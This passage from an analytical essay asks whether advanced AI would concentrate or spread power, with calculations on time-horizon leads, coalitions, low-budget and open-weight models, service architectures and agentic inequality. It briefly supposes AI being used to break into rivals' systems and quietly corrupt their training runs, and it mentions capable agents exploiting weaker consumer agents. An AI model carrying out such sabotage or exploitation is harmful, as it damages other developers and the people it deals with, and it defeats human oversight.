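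This evidence is more about what capability costs than what it achieves. Halving an AI's error rate lets it finish jobs that are about twice as long, which may well be worth the price. A leader also might not need a large advantage. If it could break into its rivals' computers and quietly corrupt their training runs, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Winning elections or buying up competitors would usually take more than a few months. Much therefore depends on whether defenders with slightly weaker AI can keep attackers out.

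### What a lead in time is worth

Under steady exponential growth, a developer that stays a fixed time ahead of its rival also stays ahead by a fixed ratio. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months. A six-month lead is therefore about 1.67 doublings (6/3.6), which makes the leader's time horizon about 3.2 times as long as its rival's (2^1.67). If the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, as the best public models now can, the rival's can do tasks of about eight and a half hours. If growth continues at this rate, both figures will be about ten times as large a year later, and the ratio will still be 3.2.

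The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's shrinks if growth slows. If capability grew only as the square of time, a company with a six-month lead would be four times as capable as its rival after one year, but only 11 percent more capable after ten.

For the ratio to widen, growth has to accelerate, and the effect depends on whether the rival accelerates too. Suppose both companies start with a doubling time of seven months, the trend that METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025. A six-month lead is then a ratio of 1.8. If the leader's doubling time suddenly halves, the outcome a year later depends on the rival:

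| What the rival does | Ratio a year later | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| speeds up at the same moment | 1.8 | 3 months |
| speeds up six months later | 3.3 | 6 months |
| doesn't speed up | 5.9 | 18 months |

The rival might speed up at once if it could use the leader's newest model in its own research, but it might not speed up at all if the leader kept that model to itself.

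Something like this acceleration has already happened at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed the company's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considers that share very uncertain. Anthropic's lead grows only if its competitors haven't sped up as much, and OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents.

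Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal differences in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

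A time horizon 3.2 times as long also doesn't make its owner 3.2 times as powerful. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks with checkable answers, and ordinary work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Power also depends on money, chips, weapons, customers and legal authority, and turning a better model into any of these takes time.

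### Coalitions against the leader

A leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several of them together. European states formed one coalition after another against Napoleon, and players of strategy games often gang up on whoever is winning. If the owners of slightly weaker AIs joined forces against the owner of the strongest, a balance of power could last a long time, even if no two owners were equally strong.

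Some people who argue that advanced AI would spread power concede that it could remove another important limit on a leader's growth. As Dai argued about companies, an organisation of loyal AI copies could avoid many of the internal conflicts that weaken human organisations, so it could grow well past the size at which those stall. Its rivals would then have to contain it.

Diminishing returns to parallel effort would both help and hinder owners with less computing power. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies (λ = 0.5), an owner with ten times a rival's computing power can run ten times as many copies of the same model but gets only about 3.2 times as much done. The rival's disadvantage is therefore much smaller in output than in computing power.

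But the rivals also gain less from working together. If the leader is twice as productive as each of them, four rivals have to pool their work to match it, not two, because 4^0.5 = 2. The coalition can be smaller if its members divide the work well enough to raise λ:

| Leader's output, relative to one rival | Rivals needed at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 0.8 | at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 3 | 2 |
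| 3 times | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 times | 25 | 8 | 5 |

However, members of a coalition can sometimes counter the leader without doing joint research. Each can refuse to sell it chips, or threaten to retaliate if it attacks any of them.

The richer owner can also avoid some of the diminishing returns by dividing its copies among unrelated projects. It gets only 3.2 times as much done if all its copies work on one problem, but it could get ten times as much done in total by splitting them among ten. Low returns to parallel effort therefore narrow its lead in a single race, such as building a better model, more than its advantage across the whole economy.

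Coalitions also take time to form. Suppose the leader starts level with its rivals and its productivity doubles relative to theirs every seven months. At λ = 0.5, it takes four rivals to match the leader after seven months, 16 after fourteen months and 64 after twenty-one. Few companies or countries can build advanced AI, so if they waited too long to form a coalition, there would be too few of them to match the leader.

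### Whether low-budget models catch up

Power could also spread because the advantage of an expensive model eventually stops mattering. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with a small, fixed budget will approach the performance of those who spend exponentially more. They measure a model by its loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and use a standard formula for how loss falls with training compute:

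L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective number of calculations in training, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training can get below. Two developers each start with $1,000. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as useful. The low-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9 times a year. The leader also spends about 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14 times a year. Their formula gives these results:

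| Years | Leader's budget | Low-budget model's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both models approach the same floor. By the twentieth year, the leader would be spending about as much as the world produces in a year to keep an advantage of 0.01. In practice, spending would have to stop growing long before then, which would help the low-budget developer further.

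The conclusion depends on subtracting one loss from the other. If we instead take the ratio of the two losses' heights above the floor, the low-budget model's is 1.2 times the leader's after one year, 7 times after ten and 52 times after twenty. Under the same formula, the leader's advantage shrinks toward zero when measured as a difference and grows without limit when measured as a ratio.

Fogelson and colleagues, who include the three people who wrote the earlier paper, worked out when each result holds. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on an exam, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no maximum, the gap usually closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate. Time horizons grow much faster than that.

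The measures can diverge widely under the formulas in their example, which assume that the leading time horizon doubles every seven months. In 2033, ten years after GPT-4's release, a model with a fixed budget would complete 92 percent of four-hour tasks and the leading model 99.9 percent, but their time horizons would be about 67 hours and 14,000 hours. Someone who only needed help with four-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference, but someone who wanted AI to run a project lasting several years would need the leading model.

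Similarly, a chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, so a better program is no more useful against people, though it still beats weaker programs. Even a tiny remaining advantage can matter a great deal in contests that magnify small leads.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that everyone trains on the same kind of data and benefits equally from better algorithms. They are unsure whether their result holds when models learn by trial and error or from AI-written text, because the models are then no longer learning to match a fixed body of human writing. Developers now rely heavily on both methods. Better algorithms also don't reach everyone at once. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from METR's public report, saying that confidential details could speed up other developers.

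The data available in 2025 only partly supported the theory. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best quickly approached the top score on a general exam. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

### Open-weight models and the computing to run them

The best public evidence on how quickly others catch up comes from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the trained network. These models indicate how long a company can keep an ability to itself after releasing a model that has it. They are not a direct test of the low-budget theory, because the companies that make the best ones have large and growing budgets.

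Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line in June and found that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models on one index would close on 3 December. Dborin doubted the prediction because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Open-weight models have evidently improved about as fast as the leading models without overtaking them. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model at computer security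 matched the scores of proprietary models from six or seven months earlier. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies keep internal.

A gap of 93 days is small enough that extra copies could make up for it. By Davidson's figures for AI research, an organisation that far behind would need to run 1.7 to 2.4 copies for each one the leader runs. But it would need more computing power than the leader, and most people who can download a model have far less.

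Many of them can't run the largest models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes about 1.56 terabytes, and the browser maker Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running it. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on a general capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

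People without the hardware can rent it, but they still have to pay for every copy they run. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. That is 24 and 230 times as much as someone with the same model and $100 a day could afford. At λ = 0.5, those researchers would get about 5 and 15 times as much done on a single problem as that person. Publishing the model therefore doesn't remove the difference, although diminishing returns make it much smaller than the difference in spending.

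### Many services instead of one agent

The balance of power also depends on whether advanced AI is a single system that can do everything. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could instead develop many AI services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or checking a proof. Other services would develop new ones. Together they could do anything that a superintelligent agent could, though none would need broad goals of its own.

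AI could still speed up its own development under this arrangement. One service might propose a better training method, another might test it and a third might look for errors, while people decided what to build next. The improvement would happen across a research industry, so no one system would have to redesign itself and become far more capable than the rest. Customers could combine services from several suppliers, replace one that became too expensive and use one company's service to check another's work.

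This arrangement would spread power only if many organisations owned the services. If one company owned them all, it would have much the same advantage as the owner of a single powerful agent. Separating the services has also become less natural since 2019, because one general model can now translate, write code and check proofs. If a hundred services relied on one company's model, customers could choose among many products but would still depend heavily on that company.

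Collections of services also work best when a task divides into parts that don't affect each other much. Designing an aircraft might require thousands of small compromises between weight, cost and safety, and a single system that considered them together could do better than separate services. Owners who wanted quick results would also be tempted to let one agent direct the services rather than have people approve each step.

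### Who gains when everyone has an agent

Cheap AI agents could help people who can't afford lawyers, accountants or assistants. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this would narrow or widen existing differences in power, and distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. These advantages can reinforce each other, so someone with many excellent agents is far ahead of someone with one mediocre agent.

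Sharp and colleagues find that agents could either spread or concentrate power in nearly every area they consider. A small company could use agents to run operations that once required a large staff, but a big one could use its private data to build better agents, attract more customers and collect more data. Citizens could have agents draft policy proposals and organise campaigns, while a wealthy group could use thousands of agents to flood a public consultation with comments. These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and Sharp and colleagues note that the effects of automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are still largely unmeasured.

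Whether AI agents spread or concentrate power probably depends on whether one person's success comes at another's expense. An agent that fills in a benefit application only has to get it right. If a free agent succeeds 95 percent of the time and an expensive one 99 percent, both help, and the poorer applicant gains most if the alternative was not to apply. But when a buyer and a dealer bargain over the price of a car, every dollar the dealer's agent gains comes from the buyer. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a more capable company agent consistently exploited a weaker consumer agent. Giving every buyer an agent would still help them compare prices and spot deceptive offers, but dealers with better agents could win back part of the gain.

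People can use open-weight models without a developer's permission, but they need enough computing power and technical skill to run them well, so open weights don't ensure equality. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might guarantee everyone a basic level of AI assistance, which they call "universal basic agency", by providing a public agent or subsidising private ones. A government that relied on a single supplier for this could strengthen that company's position.

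Wider access would also spread the power to do harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous uses, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, require only a fixed level of ability. Once cheap models reached that level, it would hardly matter that the leading ones were better. Restricting the sale of advanced chips could delay this but wouldn't prevent it if hardware and algorithms kept improving.
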